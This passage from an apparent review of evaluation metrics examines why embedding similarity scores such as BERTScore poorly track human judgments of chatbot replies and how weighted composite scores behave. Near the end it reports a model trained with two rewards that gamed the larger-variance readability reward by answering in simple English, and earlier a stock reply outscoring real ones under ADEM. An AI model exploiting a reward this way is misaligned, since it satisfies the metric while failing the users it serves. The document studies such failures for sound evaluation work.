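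Later work has qualified the picture of the cone. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) breaks the cosine down by dimension and reports that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the result for any two tokens. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that the average cosine mainly reflects where the vectors are centered rather than how they are spread around that center. This is because, for unit vectors, the average cosine equals ‖**μ**‖², the squared length of the mean. These corrections matter for studying the shape of the space, but they don't help an evaluator who uses the plain cosine, because every score includes the common part, whatever its cause.

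Sentence-embedding models differ widely in how closely their vectors cluster around a shared direction. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, calculated the mean vector of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. Its length ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small. Squaring the length gives the average cosine between two random sentences, which is about 0.04 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.74 for e5-small. With e5-small, a vector along the mean direction would have an average cosine of 0.86 with these sentences, whatever they were about. Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long mean vectors after seeing their early results, so their sample can't show how common such models are.

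The mean embedding seems to depend more on the model than on the texts. For a multilingual relative of e5-small, the mean embedding of sentences from ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the mean for English sentences alone. Some of the unevenness in the embeddings is also useful. When Ren and colleagues used whitening to remove nearly all of it from five models' embeddings, every model did worse on its tasks, one by more than 5 percentage points.

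Embeddings from one recent model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are much less crowded. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* to compare replies from 18 language models to 279 prompts. Two replies picked at random had an average cosine of only about 0.1, while replies by different models to the same prompt averaged 0.82. One pair scored 0.85 even though the replies gave different definitions and covered different material, and human annotators rated their similarity in meaning at 3 out of 5. The study compared replies with each other, not with a query, but its results suggest that a shared subject can produce a high score even when the embeddings are well spread out.

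### Does crowding favor generic replies?

Crowding compresses scores without necessarily changing their order. Suppose every text has the same cosine *a* with the mean direction, and let *c* be the cosine between what is left of the query and of the reply once that common part is removed. The full cosine is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{r}) = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,c$$

When *a* is 0.86, two replies with *c* values of 0.2 and 0.6 have full cosines of 0.79 and 0.90. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, but the better match still scores higher. Baseline rescaling reverses this kind of shift.

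A generic reply gains from crowding only if it lies closer to the mean than other replies. Suppose a generic reply has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean direction and nothing else in common with the query. It scores 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.82, while an ordinary unrelated reply scores 0.74. An ordinary reply would need a *c* of about 0.3 to match the generic one.

Texts that are close to very many others are called hubs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that hubs are a natural property of high-dimensional data and emerge as the number of dimensions grows. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) attributes them to "spatial centrality", the tendency of items near the mean to be the nearest neighbors of many others. That explanation concerns straight-line distance, but distance and cosine produce the same ranking for unit vectors,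 because the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos θ.

Sentence embeddings can also have hubs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures them by listing the ten nearest neighbors of every sentence and counting how many lists each sentence appears in. With no hubs, every sentence would appear in about ten lists. The "robinhood score" is the share of places on these lists that would have to be reassigned to other sentences to make the counts equal.

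A hub is not necessarily a bland text, and a text may be close to many questions for good reason. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) remarks that researchers have worked on removing hubs but have seldom asked whether they are always a nuisance. The geometry allows a generic reply to be a hub, but we would have to test actual replies to find out whether one is.

### What does a cosine measure?

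Some researchers doubt that a cosine between learned vectors reliably measures similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that learn two matching sets of vectors, such as one for customers and one for films. In some of these models, stretching one set along a dimension and shrinking the other to compensate changes the cosines but leaves every prediction the same, so the data can't be used to determine which cosines are correct. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

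*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the problem but attributes it to a mismatch between how a model was trained and how people use its vectors. If training already scales every vector to length 1, the freedom to stretch the vectors disappears and the cosine is well defined. By that standard, the doubt applies to BERTScore, since BERT learns its vectors by predicting hidden words, and much less to sentence-embedding models trained with cosines. BERTScore's results on translation suggest that BERT's vectors are useful anyway. A well-defined cosine still measures closeness, so reply B keeps its advantage.

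### Shared question words and grammar

The router example counted only content words, but BERTScore normally counts every token. Matches on "what" and "why" inflated the early scores in *TrueReason*. Li, Cukurova and Bulathwela (2025) had the same problem in *A Novel Approach to Scalable and Automatic Topic-Controlled Question Generation in Education*. They trained a small language model to write questions for teachers and used BERTScore to compare each generated question with a learner's question on the intended topic.

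Even with common words removed, the BERTScore results were very close together. Questions that the main model wrote on the right topic averaged 0.859, and those it wrote on a different topic averaged 0.830. A measure based on links between Wikipedia articles gave 0.727 and 0.132. For a simpler baseline model, BERTScore gave both kinds of question 0.859, while the Wikipedia measure separated them clearly, at 0.615 and 0.070.

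Li and colleagues also showed four people 30 of the learners' questions, each with two generated ones, and asked them to choose the generated question that was closer to the original. The chosen question got a 1 and the other a 0. BERTScore's average error against these marks was 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the Wikipedia measure, and only slightly better than the error of about 0.5 from giving every question the same score. But this test penalizes any score with a narrow range, even if it ranks the questions correctly. If BERTScore had given 0.86 to every chosen question and 0.83 to every rejected one, it would have ranked all the pairs correctly and still had an error of about 0.49.

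*TrueReason* isn't separate evidence, since it shares an author with the other paper and gives the same BERTScores for the same two models.

Both papers compare questions with questions. Most chatbot replies are statements, so words like "what" and "why" will match less often, but a chatbot that answers with another question could score higher. For example, "How would you like to reset the password on your router?" matches both the words and the grammar of the user's question.

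The effect of other function words is harder to estimate. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most context-dependent vectors, so the vectors for "the" in a query and in a reply may be less alike than the shared spelling suggests. In the newer embedding model that Qiu and colleagues used, similarity between two replies correlated at 0.39 with the similarity of their function words and at 0.53 to 0.54 with the similarity of their grammar. Replies that mean the same thing tend to have similar grammar anyway, so these correlations don't prove that grammar itself raises the score.

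### Replies with no content

Reply D, "I'm not sure, it depends", scores 0.30 in the worked example, the same as the reply about the ferry. It repeats none of the query's content words, which is how reply B raises its score. A content-free reply can also score higher by matching function words or having an embedding near the mean, but both effects depend on the model.

ADEM, the Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model of 2017, shows how unpredictable the second effect can be. It is a neural network trained on human ratings of Twitter replies, and it scores a reply from 1 to 5 using vectors for the context **c**, a reference reply **r** and the reply under test **r̂**:

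$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top}M\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top}N\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The matrices *M* and *N* start as identity matrices, so before training the score is the sum of the reply's dot products with the context and the reference, shifted and rescaled. Training then adjusts the matrices to fit the human ratings.

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested ADEM on three-turn Twitter conversations that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave the real replies an average score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Reversing the word order in each reply left the average at 2.75. Repeating the context scored higher than the real reply, as one would expect from a score based on similarity to the context.

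| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| "Fantastic! How are you?" | 3.18 |
| The context, repeated | 3.03 |
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| "I will do" | 2.69 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 |

"Fantastic! How are you?" outscored the real reply in 86.93% of conversations. The other two stock replies scored slightly below the real one, so having no content wasn't enough to outscore it. For any one conversation, the score is the dot product of the reply's vector and a fixed direction, minus a constant. By the same reasoning as in the mean-direction proof, the fixed reply that scores highest on average is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the average of those directions. Of the three stock replies, "Fantastic! How are you?" happened to have the largest.

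Sai and colleagues attribute the clustered scores to vectors that point in similar directions. They measured "conicity", the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector, and found it was 0.59 for 200,000 Twitter replies. For unit vectors, conicity equals the length of the mean vector, so ADEM's vectors were about as clustered as those of some sentence-embedding models that Ren and colleagues tested later. Sai and colleagues argue that multiplying vectors together, as ADEM does, draws them toward their mean. Another likely cause of the clustered scores is that ADEM learned by minimizing squared error, which encourages a model to predict the average rating when the correct rating is uncertain.

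A high ADEM score did not guarantee a good reply either. Sai and colleagues searched a large collection of tweets for the replies that ADEM would score highest in a given conversation. Human raters gave 250 of these replies an average score of 1.9 out of 5.

### Embedding models trained on questions and answers

The argument so far assumes that an answer's words are far from the question's, but training can change that. Many retrievers learn from pairs of a query and a passage that answers it, which moves the two vectors closer together and pushes unrelated passages away. After enough examples, "Shakespeare" may lie close to "Who wrote Hamlet?" even though they differ in meaning.

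Fayyaz and colleagues tested whether retrievers score a document higher when it contains the answer to a query. One query was for the sister city of Leonessa, in Italy. The two documents differed only in their openings. One began with the fact that the town is twinned with Gonesse, in France, and the other with a sentence about where Leonessa is. Dragon+ and a related model, both trained on labelled search queries and passages, gave clearly higher scores to documents with the answer. Contriever, trained without such labels, tended to give higher scores to the documents without it. Its training pairs came from different parts of the same document, and two such parts usually share a subject without one answering the other.

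The advantage of labelled training can disappear when other features favour a document without the answer. In a harder test, Fayyaz and colleagues asked who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeated the title several times and described the reviews as mixed. The other included the publisher's name, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. This is close to a worst case, since few chatbots would bury an answer like that, but the document they usually chose, like reply B, repeats the subject without giving an answer.

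Models that do recognize answers may be recognizing those their underlying language models already rate as likely. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. For each retriever, they chose 1,000 facts where the underlying language model rated the standard answer as more likely than the alternative. The more strongly the language model favored the standard answer, the more the retriever tended to favor the sentence containing it. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, with the highest for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding. Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs, also showed the effect, at 0.29, so training on such pairs is not the only source of the bias.

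In a second test, the sentence with the standard answer gave a different fact from the one requested. For a query about somebody's birthplace, the sentence might say that the person worked in the city where they were born. The correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.30, but still positive for all eight retrievers. Avigad and colleagues used short template sentences and one-token answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary replies is uncertain.

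Reply A could therefore score higher than reply B if the embedding model has learned to associate questions about router passwords with answers that mention a recessed button. This association would raise the score less for a correct reply about an unusual router whose reset option is in a phone app. It might even somewhat raise the score of a reply that told the user to press the recessed button and unplug the router permanently.

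## Does the score agree with human judgments?

Based on the geometry, a query-reply similarity score should separate on-topic replies from off-topic ones but may rank the on-topic ones wrongly. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022) ran the closest test with human ratings and found that such scores agreed only weakly with people's judgments of relevance. The highest correlation for any cosine measure was 0.30, on one collection of conversations, and the same measure's correlation was close to zero on the others.

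### Four collections of rated conversations

Researchers had tested many relevance scores only on their own data, so there was no way to compare them. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz ran a range of scores on four public English datasets in which people had rated how relevant each reply was to the conversation so far.

| Collection | Conversations | Replies to each | Source of the replies | Random replies? |
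|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMOD | 4,750 excerpts from films | 2 | Film dialogue | Yes, half of them |
| USR-TC | 60 chats about assigned reading | 6 | Two people and a Transformer model | No |
| P-DD | 200 single lines of everyday talk | 1 | An LSTM, an older type of neural network | No |
| FED | 375 points in longer conversations | 1 | People and two chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku | No |

The ratings ran from 1 to 5 in HUMOD and P-DD and from 1 to 3 in the other two datasets. Raters did not always agree. The correlation between raters on USR-TC was 0.56, so it would be unfair to expect a formula's correlation with human ratings to be close to 1.

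### How well did the cosines do?

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested three ways of computing the cosine between the conversation and the reply. The first averages fixed word vectors from fastText, an older method. The second max-pools BERT's contextual embeddings. The third uses the single vector BERT produces for predicting whether one sentence follows another, a task it was trained on in addition to filling in hidden words.

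They also tested scorers that learn from examples. Fine-tuned next-utterance prediction works much like BERT-RUBER. GRADE represents the topics of a conversation as a graph and trains on wrong replies that are harder to reject than random ones. It was designed to measure coherence, which overlaps with relevance.

The table gives the correlation with the average human rating, using Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's.

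| Score | HUMOD | USR-TC | P-DD | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, averaged fastText vectors | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Cosine, max-pooled BERT vectors | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Cosine, next-sentence features | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| BERT's own next-sentence predictor | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Next-utterance prediction, fine-tuned on HUMOD | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
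| GRADE | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.13 is very weak. If scores and ratings both followed a bell curve, the score would put two randomly chosen replies in the same order as people about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GRADE's correlation of 0.61 would correspond to about 72%.

None of the cosines did well on every collection. The next-sentence features gave the best cosine on P-DD and the worst on FED. Their results also varied within one collection. The correlation was 0.23 on the half of USR-TC that Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz set aside for validation, and 0.08 on the half they used for testing. Each half has only 180 replies, so chance alone could move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. The difference between 0.13 and 0.20 could therefore be due to chance, but the correlations are low almost throughout.

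The trained scorers were better on average but unreliable. GRADE had the highest correlation on two collections and no correlation on USR-TC. Part of its success on P-DD probably comes from having trained on DailyDialog, the source of P-DD's conversations. The fastText cosine, the simplest score, had the highest correlation on USR-TC, at 0.26. People in those chats were discussing something they had read, so a relevant reply would often repeat its names and terms, and a cosine works best when replies do that.

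The third and fourth rows of the table come from the same BERT model. On HUMOD, the correlation with human ratings was 0.08 for the cosine between next-sentence features and 0.59 for BERT's prediction of whether the reply follows the conversation. The predictor processes both texts together, so it can detect how a question and an answer fit each other. The cosine compares two vectors that BERT computes separately, and it is high only if they are alike. In one HUMOD excerpt, a character asks, "Did your wishes ever come true?" and another answers, "Sometimes." Raters gave the answer 4.67 out of 5, although it shares no words with the question and names no subject.

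Scorers trained on examples don't always agree well with human judgments either. Ghazarian and colleagues compared their trained scorers with human ratings of 300 query-reply pairs. The scorer that averaged word2vec vectors and was trained with cross-entropy had a Spearman correlation of 0.06 with the ratings. The original RUBER design reached 0.30. Replacing its word vectors with BERT's raised this only to 0.31, though the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, rose from 0.28 to 0.38.

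### What were the wrong replies?

How much a relevance test shows depends on the replies it compares with the good ones. HUMOD uses random lines from elsewhere in the films. After a conversation about making wishes, for example, the random line was "What's your real name?", which raters gave the lowest possible mark. Rejecting that line requires recognizing the topic of the conversation, but not telling a useful answer from a bland one.

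Random sampling sometimes produces a content-free reply. In another excerpt, the random line was "I guess so", which had an average rating of 3, only a point below the real line's. But HUMOD has no labels for such replies, so its overall correlation can't show how a score treats them. The other three collections contain no random replies. Some of their replies are probably bland, but there are no labels for those either.

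Off-topic competitors can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests the router question with reply A (specific and helpful), reply B (generic but on-topic) and *k* off-topic replies. People prefer A to B, and prefer both to anything off-topic. Now take a score that always gets A and B the wrong way round and everything else right. There are 2*k* + 1 pairs in which people have a preference, and the score agrees with them on all but one:

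$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2k}{2k+1}$$

Agreement rises from 67% with one off-topic reply to 89% with four and 95% with ten, but the score has not improved. It still ranks the evasion above the answer every time.

That makes the HUMOD result more surprising. Half of its replies are random, so it should suit a measure of topic, yet the BERT cosine reached only 0.13. The score did poorly even at the easier task of spotting replies that don't belong, so a bias towards bland replies can't be the main explanation. Some of the failure is probably due to the film dialogue, where lines are short and often leave the subject unsaid, as in "Sometimes". The model may explain more, because Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz used the smaller version of BERT from 2018, which hadn't been trained to make cosines meaningful.

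### Evidence from scores that use a reference

Most other studies compare the reply with a reference, which is a known good reply. This tests the embeddings and the matching on conversation, but not using the query in place of the reference.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential test from before BERT existed. Volunteers read 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one from a person, three from different chatbots and one picked at random. The volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

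Greedy matching, one of the scores, works almost like BERTScore but uses fixed word vectors. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.21 on Twitter and 0.05 on Ubuntu. Averaged word vectors reached 0.23 on Twitter and −0.14 on Ubuntu. No score had a significant correlation on Ubuntu. The volunteers' ratings were consistent. When Liu, Lowe and colleagues split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

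In one Twitter conversation, somebody wrote that they had never felt sadder, and a chatbot replied that it was "just so happy for you". This reply received high embedding scores. The reference reply told the person they were welcome, and Liu, Lowe and colleagues suggest that "happy" and "welcome" lie close together in the embedding space. They conclude that such scores can be interpreted as measuring topicality, or how close the reply's subject is to the reference's.

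Using more references helps a little. *REAM# (2021)* reports that increasing the number of reference replies per conversation from 3 to 40 raised BERTScore's correlation with human judgments from 0.355 to 0.431, and BLEU's from 0.340 to 0.425. Few developers could afford to collect 40 good answers to every question, and the agreement would still be moderate.

### Consistent scores that miss what users prefer

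A score can separate chatbots reliably without measuring what people care about. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021) tested scores for both properties in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*. They ran 23 systems on questions from MSDialog, a collection of conversations from a support forum for Microsoft products, and counted how many of the 253 pairs of systems differed significantly on each score. BERTScore separated 60.5% of the pairs, more than most of the other scores. On a second collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, it separated 64.8%, the highest share of any score.

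Liu, Zhou and Wilson then checked whether the scores agreed with users. Forum members could vote for answers they found helpful. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question and treated the one with more votes as the preferred answer, provided it had more than five. BERTScore, comparing each answer with one the asker had accepted, gave the preferred answer the higher score 56.84% of the time, compared with 50.02% for choosing at random. BERT-RUBER reached 72.95%, but it had the advantage of training on the same collection.

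Helpfulness votes are closer than relevance ratings to what the person asking wants to know, so 56.84% is a discouraging result. A developer who looked only at the first test would have thought BERTScore was one of the better choices.

BERTScore's agreement on Wizard of Wikipedia was 90.76%. In that collection, a person picked a sentence from Wikipedia and wrote a reply based on it. The test measured whether a score could tell the picked sentence from one the person had passed over, using the written reply as the reference. The 90.76% figure is misleading because the picked sentence shares many words with the reply, so even BLEU scored above 90%.

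Liu, Zhou and Wilson point out that an answer can be relevant without being informative, but they didn't collect human ratings of informativeness. Instead they used LEPOR, another automatic formula, because an earlier study had found that it agreed best with human raters. LEPOR also compares the answer with a reference, so a score's agreement with LEPOR is not independent evidence that the score rewards information.

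### An evasion that people found relevant

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalScore*, asked people about relevance and specificity separately. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections and, for each conversation, showed annotators pairs drawn from one human reply and three chatbot replies. The questions included which reply was more on-topic, which gave more "unique and non-generic information", and which was better overall. Three people judged each of the 1,800 pairs.

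BERTScore, using the human reply as its reference, had almost no correlation with the relevance judgments (Spearman −0.01, 0.07 and 0.00 on the three collections). GRADE, which had reached 0.61 on HUMOD, reached at most 0.02. But GPT-4, prompted to rate the replies directly, also stayed below 0.09, so the poor results are not limited to embeddings. All four replies were fluent and most were roughly on-topic, so the differences between them were much smaller than in a test with random replies.

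In one conversation about renting a flat, the caller's last question is how much the rent is. Each reply could receive up to nine points for relevance, one from each of three annotators in each of three comparisons.

| Reply | Relevance (out of 9) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The human reply, giving a rent of $200 a month | 9 | 1.0 |
| "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money." | 8 | 0.855 |
| A summary of the flat's details, with a rent of $6,487,258 | 7 | 0.843 |
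| "It looks nice. Would you like to see it?" | 2 | 0.846 |

The human reply scored 1.0 because it was the reference. The other three replies had nearly the same BERTScore, although annotators gave one of them two points and another eight.

The annotators rated an evasive reply almost as relevant as the one that stated the rent, and under the narrow definition of relevance they were right. If people rated the router replies for relevance alone, A and B might well both get full marks, and then no ranking of the two would count as a mistake. Collecting more relevance ratings therefore can't show that a score ranks evasions above answers.

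### Long and generic answers

In *SMILE*, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied answers to factual questions, where it is easier to judge which reply is better. They took 25 answers from each of nine benchmarks covering text, images and video. Four of the researchers rated these 225 answers as clearly incorrect, unclear or clearly correct, also considering relevance and clarity. They found that long or generic answers were a common cause of errors by automatic evaluators.

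| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.382 |
| Cosine between sentence embeddings | 0.486 |
| Checking whether the answer contains the reference | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.683 |
| SMILE | 0.761 |

The table shows Pearson correlations, and every evaluator in it used a reference answer. SMILE is Kendre and colleagues' own score, which combines sentence similarity with a keyword check. Searching the answer for the reference text correlated better with human judgments than either embedding score did. This method has an advantage on factual questions because the reference is often a single word or number.

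The embedding scores failed in two ways. A correct answer in a long paragraph could score low when the reference was just "yes", because most of the paragraph had no counterpart in the reference. A short, wrong answer could score high if it was on the right subject. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made a different kind of mistake when it accepted one wrong answer that came with a neatly organized table. This is an example of LLM judges' known tendency to favor concrete detail. An LLM judge can therefore overrate a specific reply, while similarity scores are more likely to overrate a vague one.

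Kendre and colleagues also used a small language model to rewrite each short reference as a full sentence, using the words of the question. For a question about the conversion rate for an event, the reference "8" became "The conversion rate of an event is 8". An answer can then match most of the reference by repeating the question, whatever number it gives, which makes this closer to a query-reply comparison.

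With the rewritten references, overall correlation fell from 0.382 to 0.324 for BERTScore and from 0.486 to 0.358 for sentence embeddings, but rose to 0.784 for GPT-4o. Kendre and colleagues report that generic non-answers got higher scores on TGIF, a benchmark of questions about short animated clips. On another benchmark, the older metrics scored fluent answers too highly when they contradicted the reference, such as an answer saying that a picture contained no bowl when it did.

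This is the most direct support for the idea that words from the question inflate the scores of empty answers, but the results are mixed. BERTScore's correlation fell on six of the nine benchmarks and rose on three, including TGIF, where it went from 0.421 to 0.674 despite the generic non-answers. With 25 answers per benchmark, changes of this size can easily be due to chance.

The experiment also shows that an absolute BERTScore means little. Kendre and colleagues converted each score into "correct" or "incorrect" on the full benchmarks. On DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, GPT-4o accepted 19% of the answers. BERTScore accepted more than 99%, both there and on seven of the other eight benchmarks. Sentence embeddings, by contrast, accepted none of the answers about videos. Raw BERTScores are high even for unrelated sentences, so a cutoff that looks strict may accept almost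 any answer.

### Where the score does help

Similarity scores agree better with human ratings when some of the replies are very bad. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic scores on ten collections of rated conversations. Six of the collections had the reference replies that BERTScore needs. BERTScore's Spearman correlation with ratings of overall quality was 0.33 on a collection of chats about assigned reading and 0.34 on one of Twitter conversations, both with replies from relatively simple chatbots. On three collections with replies from stronger systems, it was 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03.

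Yeh and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they apply mainly to scores that count shared words. Weak chatbots sometimes produce replies made up entirely of irrelevant words, which a comparison with a reference is enough to catch. Better chatbots make subtler mistakes, and chatbots have by now improved a great deal. If this explanation is right, the score becomes less useful as they improve, because a chatbot that nearly always stays on the subject makes few of the mistakes the score can catch.

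*QRelScore (2022)* reports a similar pattern for computer-generated questions about a text. BERTScore correctly gave low scores to poor questions, but it did badly on good ones and could penalize reasonable questions. It can therefore serve as a rough filter that removes some of the worst items, but its ranking of the rest is not reliable.

Newer embedding models are probably better at filtering out off-topic replies than the BERT cosine that did so poorly on HUMOD. Qiu and colleagues found that replies to the same prompt were far more similar to each other than random pairs of replies were, so a reply about the ferry to Mull should be easy to spot among replies about routers. However, they compared replies with other replies, and a reply will usually resemble another reply more than it resembles the question.

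If a chatbot sometimes retrieves the wrong document or loses track of the conversation, its developer could reasonably use a low cosine to flag replies for a person to check. The developer should first test the cutoff on real replies from that chatbot, because results vary too much across the four collections to assume that it will work. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz similarly advise collecting some human ratings from the intended setting and using them to choose which score to use.

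### The comparison that is missing

A search found no studies that compute BERTScore between query and reply and check it against human ratings, and none that test a query-reply cosine on generic and specific replies to the same question when both replies are on-topic. Such work may exist, but the claim that reply B outscores reply A currently rests on the formula, worked examples, and related results from search and question answering. It is unknown how often this happens with real replies.

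Feng and colleagues' annotations would be a good starting point for testing whether the score is biased towards generic replies. Their annotators could answer "both are good" to any question, so some pairs may contain two replies that people considered equally relevant but not equally specific. A researcher could compute BERTScore between the conversation and each reply in those pairs, then count how often the more specific reply scored higher. With 200 pairs and an unbiased score, that would happen in between 43% and 57% of pairs in 19 out of 20 such experiments. A result well below 43% would be direct evidence of the bias. The researcher would also need ratings of helpfulness, since a reply can be specific without helping the person who asked.

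## What happens when relevance is weighted against other terms?

Developers who know that similarity can favor vague replies will probably not rely on it alone. They usually use a composite score, which combines several scores into one number, most often as a weighted sum. SMILE is one example, and other composites add safety or factual accuracy to helpfulness. If one term favors vague replies and another favors specific ones, the two errors might cancel out. Whether they do depends on the weights and on the scale of each term, which is easier to overlook.

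### The weight at which two replies tie

Let *R* be a reply's similarity to the query and *Q* its informativeness, both between 0 and 1. With a weight *w* on similarity, the composite score is

$$S = wR + (1-w)Q$$

Suppose the first reply is more informative and the second is more similar to the query. They tie when the second reply's advantage in similarity, multiplied by *w*, equals the first reply's advantage in informativeness, multiplied by 1 − *w*. Solving for *w* gives

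$$w^{*} = \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{(Q_1 - Q_2) + (R_2 - R_1)}$$

The more informative reply wins at any weight below *w**, and the more similar reply wins at any weight above it.

In the router example, the earlier *F*₁ scores were 0.50 for A (specific and helpful), 0.83 for B (generic but on-topic) and 0.30 for C (about the ferry). Suppose their informativeness scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. C could realistically score as high as A because many automatic measures of informativeness depend only on the reply, for example on how rare its words are, and "Mull" is a rare word whatever the user asked.

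Replies A and B tie when the weight on similarity is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.33), or about 0.68. Replies B and C tie when it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.53), or about 0.57. A beats C at any similarity weight above 0 because the two are equally informative and A is more similar to the query.

| Weight on similarity | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | A, B, C |
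| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.42 | B, A, C |

The responses are ranked correctly only when the weight on similarity is between about 0.57 and 0.68. Equal weights, the obvious default, rank a ferry timetable above a vague remark about routers. Weights above the range bring back the original problem of ranking the evasive response above the answer.

An evaluator who only wants to pick the best of the three replies can use any weight below 0.68. The order of B and C matters when no helpful reply is available, or when the evaluator compares a vague chatbot with one that loses track of the conversation.

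The range of workable weights depends on how far A's similarity exceeds C's. If A scored 0.35 instead of 0.50, the range would shrink to between 0.57 and 0.59. If A were no more similar to the query than the ferry reply, no weight would put all three in the right order.

The range also changes from one question to the next. If a second question has the same similarities but its generic reply contains a little more information, with a *Q* of 0.5, the right order requires a weight between 0.43 and 0.55. That doesn't overlap with the range for the router question, so no single weight works for both. A developer who tunes *w* on a sample of questions can only find the value that makes the fewest mistakes.

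A better measure of informativeness would help more than a better weight. If *Q* counted only information that bears on the question, as Finch and Choi's definition requires, the ferry reply might score 0.1. B would then score higher than C at every weight, and any *w* below 0.68 would work. Similarity could even be dropped (*w* = 0), because *Q* would already account for relevance.

### Why the scale of the similarity score matters

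Suppose the raw scores in the router example fall between 0.80 and 1, as BERTScores tend to, and each equals 0.8 + 0.2*R*. A then scores 0.90, B 0.966 and C 0.86. Similarity alone still ranks them B, A, C, but the gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.33 to 0.066, while the gap in informativeness is still 0.7.

These raw scores produce the right order only with a weight between about 0.87 and 0.91. The weight of 0.6 that worked before now gives A 0.90, C 0.88 and B 0.66, so the ferry reply scores nearly the same as the helpful one.

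Adding a constant to every similarity score doesn't change the order, because every reply gains the same amount, but multiplying the scores can. If a developer multiplies every *R* by *b*, the odds *w*/(1 − *w*) at which two replies tie are divided by *b*. Here *b* is 0.2, so the odds are five times as high. This means baseline rescaling can change the ranking in a weighted sum, though it can't change a ranking based on BERTScore alone. Switching to an embedding model with more crowded vectors can also change the ranking, even if the weights stay the same.

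Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this for sums of several scores. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of term *i*, a measure of how widely its values are spread, and let σ be the standard deviation of the total *T*. The correlation between the term and the total is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, T) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

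The covariances measure how much the terms rise and fall together. If the terms are unrelated, the covariances are zero and each term's correlation with the sum is σᵢ/σ. Two unrelated terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with their sum, so the first term has very little influence when the weights are equal.

If the terms conflict, their covariances are negative, and a term can even correlate negatively with the total. In the router example, with equal weights, the correlation between similarity and the composite score across the three replies is −0.58, even though similarity has a positive weight.

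Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, and training raised readability at the expense of accuracy. One model ended up answering in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability but was useless as a translation.

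For that model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers put the two rewards on a common scale before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8%.

### Standardizing each term

In that experiment, the program put the terms on a common scale by standardizing them. For each term, it subtracted the group's mean score and divided by the group's standard deviation, which gave every term a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, with standardizing, stretching or shifting a term's scores beforehand does not change the final order.

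In the router example, the standard deviations are about 0.22 for similarity and 0.33 for informativeness. After standardizing, the order is correct only with a weight between 0.47 and 0.58. Equal weights now work, with scores of 0.25 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.20 for C. The raw scores between 0.80 and 1 give exactly the same results.

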